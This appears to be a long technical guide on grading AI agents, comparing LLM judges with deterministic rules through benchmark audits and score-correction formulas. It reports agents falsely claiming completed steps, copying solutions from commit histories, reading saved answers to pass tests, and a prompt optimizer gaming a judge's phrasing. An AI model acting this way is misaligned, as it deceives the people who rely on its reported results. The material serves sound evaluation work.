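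The same model did far worse when it saw only the request and the final reply. Four of the faults leave the reply unchanged, yet it still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs containing them, depending on the fault. Those figures look like partial success until one compares them with the correct runs:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

For these four faults the result was zero. The judge's input lacked the evidence, as with GroundEval's missing page, so the judge received identical text in both cases and flagged both equally often. Access to the log alone was not quite enough. Paired discrimination on these faults was 0.69 when the judge saw every step but was asked only about the reply, and 1.00 when it was asked to check each step.

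These results probably overstate how well the judge would do on real logs. Every correct run followed the same six-step script, which makes departures easy to spot. In 75 of the faulty runs, the reply also stated an amount that differed from the refund, giving the judge a second clue. Because the test included only 100 correct runs, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, almost half of the judge's flags would be wrong. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also every correct one.

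Logs often include the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only the reasoning changed judges' verdicts. An evaluator who wants a verdict on actions alone can leave the reasoning out of the judge's input.

### Judges that inspect the environment

Defenders of model judging can reply that these tests handicap the judge by giving it only text. A log may show that the agent saved a file but not what the file contains. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that gather the missing evidence themselves before deciding, for example by opening files, querying a database or searching the web.

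*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps, using 155 tasks and 516 trajectories that cover web research, files and databases, and office software. For the last two groups, the researchers replayed each run to recreate its end state and let the judge explore it. The main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of runs the judge passed that were real successes) and recall (the share of real successes that the judge passed).

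Access to tools raised GPT-5 mini's average F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5 mini scored with them. In a smaller test of other models, however, tools lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks from 69.8 to 62.7.

F1 favors lenient judges. The published error rates imply that a judge that passed every run would score about 67, more than GPT-5 mini or DeepSeek scored without tools. It is fairer to average a judge's accuracy on successful runs with its accuracy on failed runs, because a judge that always gives the same answer then scores 50%. By this measure, tools did improve both judges, raising GPT-5 mini from about 61% to 73% and DeepSeek from 65% to 75%, though both still made many errors.

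Those errors often involved passing a failed run, which is the more dangerous mistake. On file tasks, DeepSeek with tools wrongly failed 9% of the successful runs, down from 30%, but it still passed 49% of the failed runs, almost the same as before. On database tasks, it passed 57% of the failed runs.

When the judges failed, they had often misread what a tool returned or drawn the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. They seldom failed because they chose the wrong tool. In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder. The judge confirmed that one copy from each of seven pairs was still in the old folder and recognised that a strict reading of the instruction would fail the run, but it accepted the agent's looser reading and passed the run.

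More interaction with the environment raised DeepSeek's scores in the areas tested, especially when the initial limit on turns was low. Increasing reasoning effort improved scores less reliably. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 with low effort, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high.

A misleading claim can sway a judge even when the judge has access to the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave four judges full access to the trajectory and tools, then added a misleading claim that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. Every judge reversed some of its correct verdicts on every dataset. The more capable judges were not clearly more resistant, and two of them changed their verdicts more often on cases where they had investigated more, though those cases may have been harder.

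The benefit of extra checks also depends on whether they can uncover information the judge doesn't already have. A comparison by You and colleagues on benchmarks of fixed pairs of text answers found no consistent advantage for judges that ran extra checks. On JudgeBench, the best judge with extra checks scored 66.7%, while the best judge without them scored 67.7%.

An agent judge may be unnecessary when code can test the end state. *AJ-Bench* labeled its file and database tasks with verification scripts, which the researchers then checked by hand, so the judges were measured against a deterministic scorer that already existed. Agent judges are more useful for tasks such as open-ended web research, where many answers are acceptable and no script can list them all.

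## Where deterministic scorers give the wrong answer

A deterministic scorer can mislead an evaluator in two ways. First, its rule can be wrong about the property it tests. AgentJudgeBench's scorer penalised a harmless change of order, and a refund check might reject a correct $42 refund because the log gives the amount as "42.00 USD". Second, the rule can be right, but the evaluator can conclude too much from it. An agent that always refunds the right amount may still be rude to customers or ignore half of their questions. Correcting the code fixes the first problem, but to learn whether the agent serves customers well, the evaluator also has to measure qualities such as politeness and whether it answers every question.

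### Successful runs that rules rejected

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared both rules and LLM judges with human experts. It used 1,302 trajectories from web agents built on four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL). The 351 tasks came from five benchmarks and included shopping, posting on forums, searching the open web and using office software. A team of six experts decided whether the agent had achieved the goal in each trajectory. Where a second expert reviewed the same trajectories, the two agreed 89.3% of the time.

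The researchers then tested the benchmarks' own rules and 12 LLM judges on 1,106 of the runs. Nine of the judges read the agent's actions and reasoning and saw the final web page as either text or a screenshot. AER and NNetNav are earlier judge designs. The last column of the table is recall divided by precision.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Successes reported per 100 real ones |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
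| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |
| GPT-4o, text | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 110 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, text | 68.8% | 81.6% | 119 |
| GPT-4o, screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% | 118 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, text | 67.7% | 79.0% | 117 |
| AER, caption of screenshot | 67.7% | 71.9% | 106 |
| AER, screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 106 |
| GPT-4o mini, screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 121 |
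| Qwen2.5-VL, screenshot | 64.5% | 86.1% | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, text | 64.3% | 89.8% | 140 |
| GPT-4o mini, text | 61.5% | 86.1% | 140 |
| NNetNav | 52.5% | 82.4% | 157 |

A pass from the rules was more trustworthy than a pass from any judge, but the rules missed 44% of the successes. As a result, they understated the agents' success rate by a third, while every judge overstated it.

The rules worked much better on simple tasks. On WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in office software, they had 100% precision and 92% recall. On WorkArena++, which has more complex tasks in the same software, recall was 38.5%. Longer tasks probably give a valid run more ways to differ from the expected result.

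A user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, and the agent correctly replied in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park. The scoring rule accepted only the exact string "Acadia National Park", so it rejected the answer.

Exact matching therefore favours agents that give short answers. This may help explain why the rules on WorkArena's older relative WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites, cost some agents far more than others:

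| Agent | Success according to experts | According to rules | According to GPT-4o judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rules lowered Claude's score by 24 points and Qwen's by only 4, which put Qwen ahead of GPT-4o. Lù and colleagues did not test whether answer length caused this. Each agent had fewer than 80 tasks, and Qwen's lead over GPT-4o came from only three tasks. The GPT-4o judge also ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, although it overstated both agents' success.

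Many of the judge's errors came from accepting the agent's account. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened one in the first row but wrote that it had found the right item, and the judge agreed. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then claimed to have applied it, and the judge repeated the claim. The judge also missed parts of the instructions. It passed an agent that found the cereal a user wanted to buy but never bought it. A rule that checked the shop's database for the order would have caught that error.

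Judges did even worse at detecting unnecessary actions that could have side effects. GPT-4o, reading the page as text, flagged 92% of the runs that contained one, but fewer than 8% of its flags were correct.

These agents and judges are now old, but the original WebArena rules still miss successes by newer models. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four settings and reviewed every run that the rules marked as a failure. They found 47 missed successes, or 9 to 14 per setting. Because they reviewed only these runs, their corrections could only raise the scores, and any runs that the rules wrongly passed still count as successes.

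The missed successes also distorted a comparison between two step limits. In one setup, raising the agent's limit from 15 to 25 steps appeared to reduce its successes from 49 to 43. After the corrections, the totals were 58 and 57, so the apparent harm almost disappeared.

### Tests that demand more than the task

The overly exact CORE-Bench rule penalised a habit of rounding in the same way, but it explains only part of Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95%. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists a score of 42.2% with CORE-Agent, the software that originally ran the model as an agent, and its page *Claude Code* lists 77.8% for the same model with Anthropic's Claude Code software. If the 77.8% score used the original grading, the change of software accounts for about 36 of the 53 points, leaving about 17 for the corrections to grading and tasks.

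A grader can penalise an agent for following instructions. Anthropic describes tasks in which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, asked models to reach a particular score but gave credit only for exceeding it. Models that aimed for the stated score, such as Claude, lost credit and did worse than models that ignored it.

Anthropic also advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, since agents often find valid approaches that the test's author didn't expect. That advice suits tests of whether an agent can produce a result, but not the shop's approval rule, because the shop wants to check that the agent asks for approval before a large refund.

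It can also be unclear whether the scoring rule or the agent is at fault. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-Bench after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Anthropic treats this as a limitation of the test, but an airline might prefer an agent that doesn't exploit loopholes.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents overly strict tests on a larger scale. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and hidden tests check its fix. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 82, or 59.4%:

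| Flaw | Problems |
|---|---:|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 49 |
| Tests check features that the description omits | 26 |
| Other | 7 |

OpenAI chose problems that o3 struggled with, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%. The 82 problems are 16% of all 500.

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name. An agent that fixes the bug but gives the function a different name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs, but the description mentions only one.

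Hidden requirements like these favour models that were trained on the original solution. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A pass on such a problem may reflect memory more than coding ability.

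OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and software engineers found 249 in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

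Some of these flaws made the tests too easy. In 9.4% of all tasks, the main problem engineers chose most often was weak tests, which an incomplete fix could pass. The best models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of that score must come from broken tasks, so a high score doesn't show that the remaining failures are the only errors.

### Working code that maintainers would not accept

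A project may not want a piece of code even when tests correctly show that it works. In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers, the people who manage a software project, would merge AI-written changes into its main code. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the changes and failed 31.

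Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with a rate of 34% received an adjusted score of 50%. The two average gaps that METR reports imply these approximate averages across the five models:

| | Passed tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
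|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before correction | 58% | 23% | 35 points |
| After correction | 58% | 34% | 24 points |

METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the corrected gap because it treats the 68% baseline as exact. That baseline comes from only 47 human-written changes, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human-written changes. If that made them more likely to accept those changes, the correction was too small and the estimated gap is too large.

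METR also tried a looser standard that accepted any change the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being ready to merge. The adjusted scores were still about half of the test scores, so minor objections to otherwise good code don't explain the gap.

The maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as unnecessary length or failure to follow the project's standards. The tests were not designed to measure code quality. METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. Other changes did not fix the problem or broke something else. In those cases, the tests failed to measure even whether the code worked, so the gap combines both ways a scorer can mislead.

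The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise their code after comments from a maintainer. METR therefore does not claim that the agents could not write acceptable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current models.

METR found little evidence of overly strict tests. It had maintainers review changes that failed the tests on 27 problems, and they would have accepted a change for only one problem. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which focused on problems that o3 often failed and checked whether the tests could reject a correct fix. METR used a small sample and checked whether the tests had rejected a change that a maintainer would accept.

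Which tests are used can matter as much as whether tests or people do the grading. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* lists results for a benchmark in which agents build on their own code through a series of checkpoints. At the highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra passed the core tests at 69% of checkpoints. It passed all the tests for a checkpoint 32% of the time, on a measure that Orlanski defines as ignoring failures at earlier checkpoints. Under the strictest rule, the figure was 16%. The leaderboard reports code bloat and verbosity separately from test results.

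### When agents can exploit a check

A scorer's error rate can change once agents have a reason to exploit its flaws. The shop's refund scorer, for example, misses an overpayment split into smaller refunds. If an agent never splits refunds, this flaw causes no errors. But suppose the shop trains the agent with a reward for pleasing simulated customers and a penalty for any run the scorer labels forbidden. Customers like larger refunds, so runs with split overpayments get a high reward and no penalty, and training makes them more common. The scorer's error rate before training is then a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards.

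Agents have found ways to pass coding tests without doing the intended work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied solutions to SWE-Bench Pro from the projects' commit histories. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark for this reason. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history left by earlier trials. The copied code may be correct and pass the tests, but that doesn't show the model could have written it.

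Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned such cases into a checklist. It covers two conditions for a valid benchmark:

- **Task validity:** an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.
- **Outcome validity:** the grader passes a run if, and only if, the agent completed the task.

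The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. They then applied it to an eleventh, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. The table includes some of the flaws they found:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes every deliberately impossible task | Such an agent scores 38% |
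| SWE-Lancer | The agent can alter the tests | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the values of the inputs but not their shape or memory layout | Correctness overstated by 31 points |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | The live websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score understated by 28 points |
| CVE-Bench | A log check looked for signs of one type of attack, not for its effect | Success overstated by 32.5 points |

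The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures are scores an agent could get by exploiting the flaw, not scores that real agents got. The KernelBench figure comes from re-examining code that an AI system had written. The OSWorld flaw penalized agents, because a correct action on a redesigned page could fail a check written for the old page.

On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing scored higher than one built on GPT-4o. Running a do-nothing agent is therefore a simple way to test a new scorer. The checklist also recommends checking the parts of the environment that should not change, which would reveal an agent that completed its task but deleted an unrelated file. For tasks that change a database, the expected result should include every state a successful agent could produce.

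An LLM judge used in place of deterministic rules can also give wrong scores. In WebArena, a judge accepted empty replies to tasks whose correct answer was "N/A", so an agent could pass those tasks without doing anything.

### Correcting rules and rescoring old runs

The main argument for keeping deterministic scorers despite these errors is that people can find the faulty rule, fix it and apply the new version to saved runs. *WebArena Verified*, for example, audited all 812 WebArena tasks, corrected faulty checks and clarified ambiguous instructions. It also replaced substring matching with comparisons that account for data type, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. These changes reduced false negatives by about 11% for the one agent tested.

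Agents must now return their answers in a fixed structure, with a separate field for the data they retrieved. This should prevent errors like the one with Acadia National Park, because the evaluator no longer has to extract the answer from a sentence. An agent that ignores the structure will fail, but the instructions describe the structure.

The new rules also remove some false positives. According to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the original benchmark could pass an agent that opened the right page but never retrieved the data the user wanted. The new version also checks which type of task the agent reports having done, so the same run fails.

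Each saved run contains the agent's answer and a record of its network traffic, so an evaluator can rescore it without restarting the websites. The results include each answer before and after normalisation, which helps the evaluator spot faulty conversions. They also include checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters the rules or tasks, so researchers can confirm that two agents were tested on the same version.

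An evaluator can use the same approach for action predicates, for example by reading the permitted runs that GAP's predicates flagged and correcting the predicates responsible. With an LLM judge, the evaluator can change the prompt and regrade the saved runs, but it is harder to predict which other verdicts will change or to explain the changes afterward.

A corrected rule can still be too narrow. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that an agent can create the requested forum post through a website's programming interface and still fail WebArena Verified's check, because the check looks for a particular request from the browser.

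Rescoring also can't fix a task with ambiguous instructions, because the agent may have done something different from what the corrected rule checks for. The evaluator has to clarify the instructions and run the task again. A rerun is also necessary if the log lacks the evidence needed to apply the corrected rule.

Finding a benchmark's errors can take several expensive rounds of review. SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to repair an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's later audit found 82 flawed problems that had all passed that review.

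## Combining rules and model judges in one evaluation

Rules mark correct work as wrong when it takes a form that nobody anticipated, and LLM judges accept claims that conflict with the log. An evaluator who uses both has to decide which one grades each criterion and which result counts when they disagree.

### Assigning each criterion to a grader

The assignment can follow four steps:

1. Write the criterion as a yes/no question about a single run.
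2. If the log or the end state settles the answer, write a rule.
3. If the answer depends on what a text means, give the question to an LLM judge, along with the evidence needed to answer it.
4. Compare the rule or judge with human labels on a sample of runs. Until it agrees with people closely enough, people grade that criterion.

The evaluator should define "closely enough" before making the comparison. Broad criteria usually need splitting first. "Handled the refund properly", for example, mixes an amount, an order of steps and a tone. For the shop's refund agent, the result might be:

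| Question | Evidence | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Was the total refund within the order total? | Tool calls, order record | Rule |
| Did the agent look up the order first? | Tool calls in order | Rule |
| Did the agent pay the amount it promised? | Messages, tool calls | Judge finds the promised amount, rule compares it with the log |
| Did the reply answer every question the customer asked? | Customer's and agent's messages | Judge |
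| Did the agent pressure the customer to take store credit? | Whole conversation | People, until someone has validated a judge |

The question about the promised amount needs both graders. The judge only reads a number from the message, so a confident tone can't lead it to conclude that the shop paid.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), divides the grading of whole deliverables in a similar way. Code grades exact values, tables, 3D shapes, simulation states and runnable programs, while models grade visual appearance and free text.

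### Which grader prevails

Suppose a rule passes 60% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, while an LLM judge passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, the way the evaluator combines them has a large effect:

| Arrangement | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rule alone | 60% | 2% |
| Judge alone | 90% | 20% |
| Pass if either grader passes | 96% | 22% |
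| Pass only if both graders pass | 54% | 0.4% |
| Majority of the rule and two such judges | 92% | 5% |

The majority vote looks best, but it depends most on the graders making independent errors. If the two judges always made the same errors, they would outvote the rule whenever it disagreed with them, and the result would be the same as using one judge alone.

*The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses the "either" arrangement. It tests agents on 175 tasks in a simulated software company, such as setting up a server or filling in a tax form. Short Python functions check most milestones, but 51 tasks (29%) also involve an LLM judge. In those tasks, the evaluator first searches for keywords and uses the judge only as a fallback.

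The fallback to a model judge can rescue a correct answer in unexpected words, but a wrong answer that contains the keyword still passes because it never reaches the judge. Xu and colleagues argue that concerns about their use of a judge "should be dismissed", since it mostly does simple extraction and three to five contributors tested the evaluators. However, the appendix that makes this argument gives no error rate for the judge.

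Agents' Last Exam avoids most disagreements by giving each check a single grader, which is code wherever possible. Its reviewers reject any task whose only scoring method is to ask a model whether the result looks correct. Sun and colleagues prefer code because a new release of the judge model could change the ranking of agents, broad questions don't separate correct work from nearly correct work, and anyone with the saved output can rerun code for free. In the published task code, 93.2% of the workflows use only code and 6.8% use a judge.

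When a model judge is unavoidable, it answers narrow yes/no questions, and code turns the answers into a score. In a task to recreate a computer game, one question is whether a screenshot has the same map layout as the original. Some questions are less precise, such as "Is the texture placement and orientation correct enough to pass?" Here the feature is specific, but the judge has to decide how good it must be.

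This policy also limits what the benchmark measures. The guidelines reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because the task has no checkable target, and suggest reproducing an existing game instead. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether an agent can design a good new game. Similarly, a shop that stopped evaluating tone because no rule could grade it would get more repeatable scores but might deploy a rude agent.

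### A vote between one rule and two judges

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) is a benchmark for diagnosing how agents misuse tools, with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the agent needs a tool, which returns a value deliberately different from the one a model would probably remember. The other 250 need no tool. Graders decide by majority vote whether the agent skipped a needed tool, ignored its result, invented data or called a tool unnecessarily.

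The voters are a rule classifier and two LLM judges, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7. If all three give different labels, the rule's label stands. Their agreement, averaged over the 19 agents in the main results, was:

| Graders | Kappa |
|---|---:|
| Rule and Qwen judge | 0.649 |
| Rule and GLM judge | 0.664 |
| Qwen judge and GLM judge | 0.773 |
| All three (Fleiss' kappa, a version for several graders) | 0.693 |

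The two judges jointly overruled the rule in 8.4% of 18,900 judgments, and 1.5% were three-way ties. The rule often failed answers that used the right value in different words. On average, agents used tools correctly in 71.1% of the relevant tasks according to the rule and 75.0% according to the vote.

This vote produces the judges' label when they agree and the rule's label when they don't. If the judges disagree, the rule's label either matches one of theirs and forms a majority, or differs from both and is used to break the tie. So the rule can never correct an error that both judges make, even when the log shows the correct answer.

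The log records whether an agent called a tool, yet raw agreement among the graders was only 89% for skipped tools (kappa 0.78) and 95% for unnecessary calls (kappa 0.23). Soni attributes the low kappa to the rarity of unnecessary calls. Rarity can explain the gap between kappa and raw agreement, but not why the graders disagreed at all. The judges may have misread the log or used a different definition, such as counting a call to the wrong tool as a skip. It would be safer to have a rule decide whether a call took place and the judges vote only on how the agent used the result.

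Eight of the 19 agents were Qwen models, so Soni also checked whether the Qwen judge favoured them. It scored the Qwen agents 5.99 percentage points lower than the GLM judge did, and the other agents 6.16 points lower. The Qwen judge was stricter with both groups by almost the same amount, which is no sign of favouritism. Soni warns that the two judges may share blind spots, which this check can't detect.

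### A rule that overrides the judge

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) lets rules overrule a judge. The paper is a field report on several months of running a system that automatically rewrites prompts to raise test scores. Nine of its ten test suites cover contracts and compliance, and the tenth covers code quality.

In each round, one model diagnoses the failed cases and another drafts a change to the prompt, called a patch. A third model, the Teacher, grades the draft. The acceptance rule has two parts:

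apply the patch only if M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

keep it only if R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S)

Here p is the patch, S is the current prompt and S ⊕ p is the patched prompt. M is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check, T is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and R is the measured pass rate on the training cases. The mechanical checks reject a patch that adds more than one example, tells the agent to read files or run commands, stops the prompt from parsing, or changes the prompt's required output. They normally also reject a patch that edits more than two instructions. The Teacher can't reverse a mechanical rejection.

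An early prototype shows why Wahi wanted such checks. Its optimizer was meant to bring a judge's 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to the reference ratings, but it replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without any ratings, and the parser filled in a 3 for every missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the broken prompt.

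A constant score can be more accurate than a real judge when the judge is too generous. If three projects deserve 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 4, 4 and 5, its average error is 1.33, while a program that always answers 3 has an average error of 0.67. A separate label for parse failures would have exposed the problem immediately. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the incident but also counts it among the automatic rejections, so it is unclear whether an automatic check ever stopped it.

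The rules made mistakes too. In the compliance suites, agents had to quote the part of a contract that broke a policy, and a scorer compared the quotation with the passage that a human reviewer had marked:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of tokens in the two passages, and the agent needed a score of at least 0.50 to pass. Suppose the reviewer marked 40 different words and the agent quoted only the 18 that state the violation. The score is 18/40 = 0.45, so the agent fails. Agents often left out standard wording or replaced it with an ellipsis, so extractions that people considered correct fell below the threshold.

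In other runs, agents found saved answers in their files and scored 100% on a suite of 47 cases. Without file access, agents scored 68.1%. A faulty test case revealed this, because no agent could have passed it without cheating. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases and treats a perfect score as a warning sign.

The optimizer also learned to use a judge's preferred phrases. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. The acceptance rule compares two pass rates deterministically, but it can't reliably prevent this because some of those rates come from an LLM judge.

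Over about 50 rounds, the system recorded 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---:|
| The pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
| The patch told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

Six patches lowered the pass rate, one of them from 88.9% to 33.3%, even though all six had passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher had approved them. Rerunning the tests was therefore the most productive safeguard. Both rejections for too many examples occurred because the optimizer's instructions allowed three examples while the check allowed only one.

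The mechanical checks run before the Teacher sees a patch, so these counts don't show how often the Teacher would have approved a patch that the checks rejected. This order saves money because the mechanical checks cost almost nothing. In one run with 100 cases, the three models used about 15,000 tokens to diagnose, draft and grade a patch, while running the test suite used about 45 million.

Wahi also has the Teacher look for passages of ten or more words copied from a training case, which code could do more reliably. A model is better used to decide whether a new instruction reflects real policy or only fits the test cases. For example, a limit on contract length could have the same wording whether it came from a published standard or the optimizer inferred it from three failed cases.

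The evidence has several limits. The suites have 9 to 100 cases, most of them fewer than 20, and each pass rate comes from one run. All the models belong to one family. In the code-quality suite, experts scored only 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model tuned to match them labelled the other 39.

These limits weaken the paper's advice on improving judges. Rewriting the rubric did not help, while asking for the reasons before the score raised exact agreement from 23 directories (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%). However, the original prompt had already matched 25. Wahi leaves the comparison with a control optimizer to a companion paper, so we can't tell from the field report how much the safeguards improved the final prompts.

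### Gating and averaging

Once every criterion has a score, the evaluator may want to combine them. A weighted average adds the scores in fixed proportions. A gate sets the total to zero if the run fails a required check, whatever its other scores. In this example, the action counts for 30% of the average and the message for 70%:

| Run | Action | Message | Weighted average | Gated score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
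| Forbidden refund, excellent message | 0 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Correct refund, poor message | 1 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

When the scores are averaged, good prose more than makes up for the forbidden refund. If the action counted for more than half of the total, a run with a forbidden action could no longer outscore a run with a permitted one, but it would still get credit for its prose.

Agents' Last Exam mostly uses gates. In one task, an agent writes instructions for a machine that cuts metal parts. If the cutting tool would collide with something, the score is 0. Otherwise it is

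0.70 × share of the surface within 0.3 mm + 0.30 × share within 2 mm

A part with 60% of its surface within 0.3 mm of the reference and 90% within 2 mm scores 0.69. Without the gate, instructions that would crash the machine could get the same score.

TheAgentCompany's partial score is a compromise:

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

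An agent that earns 4 of 8 points scores 0.25. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%, which implies it earned about 48% of the points on an average task. The formula rewards complete work but doesn't treat any particular failure as unacceptable. GroundEval's penalty for access violations is another compromise, because it reduces the score, but usually not to zero.

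A gate makes the grader's false positives more damaging. If a rule wrongly flags 4% of permitted runs, those runs all score zero, however good they were. Gates also hide partial progress. In a music task in Agents' Last Exam, an agent exported one of three required files and scored 0. That score suits a client who needs all three files, but a developer can learn little from it about whether the agent is improving.

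Even with a gate, good prose can offset forbidden actions when scores are averaged over many runs. Suppose agent X makes a forbidden refund in 6% of runs and its messages average 0.90, while agent Y never makes one and its messages average 0.80. If X's message quality is the same in permitted and forbidden runs, its average gated score is 0.94 × 0.90 = 0.85, compared with 0.80 for Y. A shop that can't tolerate forbidden refunds needs a separate limit on how often they occur.

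### Correcting a rate estimated by a judge

A judge's errors also distort the rates that an evaluation reports. Suppose an LLM judge looks for replies that pressure customers to take store credit, and flags 12% of 1,000 runs. Two properties of the judge determine what that figure means:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real cases that the judge flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of clean runs that the judge correctly leaves unflagged.

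The flagged runs are a mixture of real cases and false positives:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.80, or 8.75%. About 74 of the 120 flagged runs are real cases and about 46 are false positives. The judge also missed about 13 real cases. The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which flags are wrong.

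The formula is known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation. It works for any grader with two labels, including a rule. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula assumes the grader is better than guessing, meaning that it flags a higher share of real cases than of clean ones.

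### Uncertainty from a small labelled sample

The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from runs that people have labelled, and a small sample makes both estimates uncertain. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate in n judged runs, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. People have labelled m₁ real cases and m₀ clean runs. Weaker judges give less precise estimates because the variance is divided by (q₀ + q₁ − 1)². If q₀ + q₁ − 1 fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the variance would be four times as large, before counting any change in the other terms.

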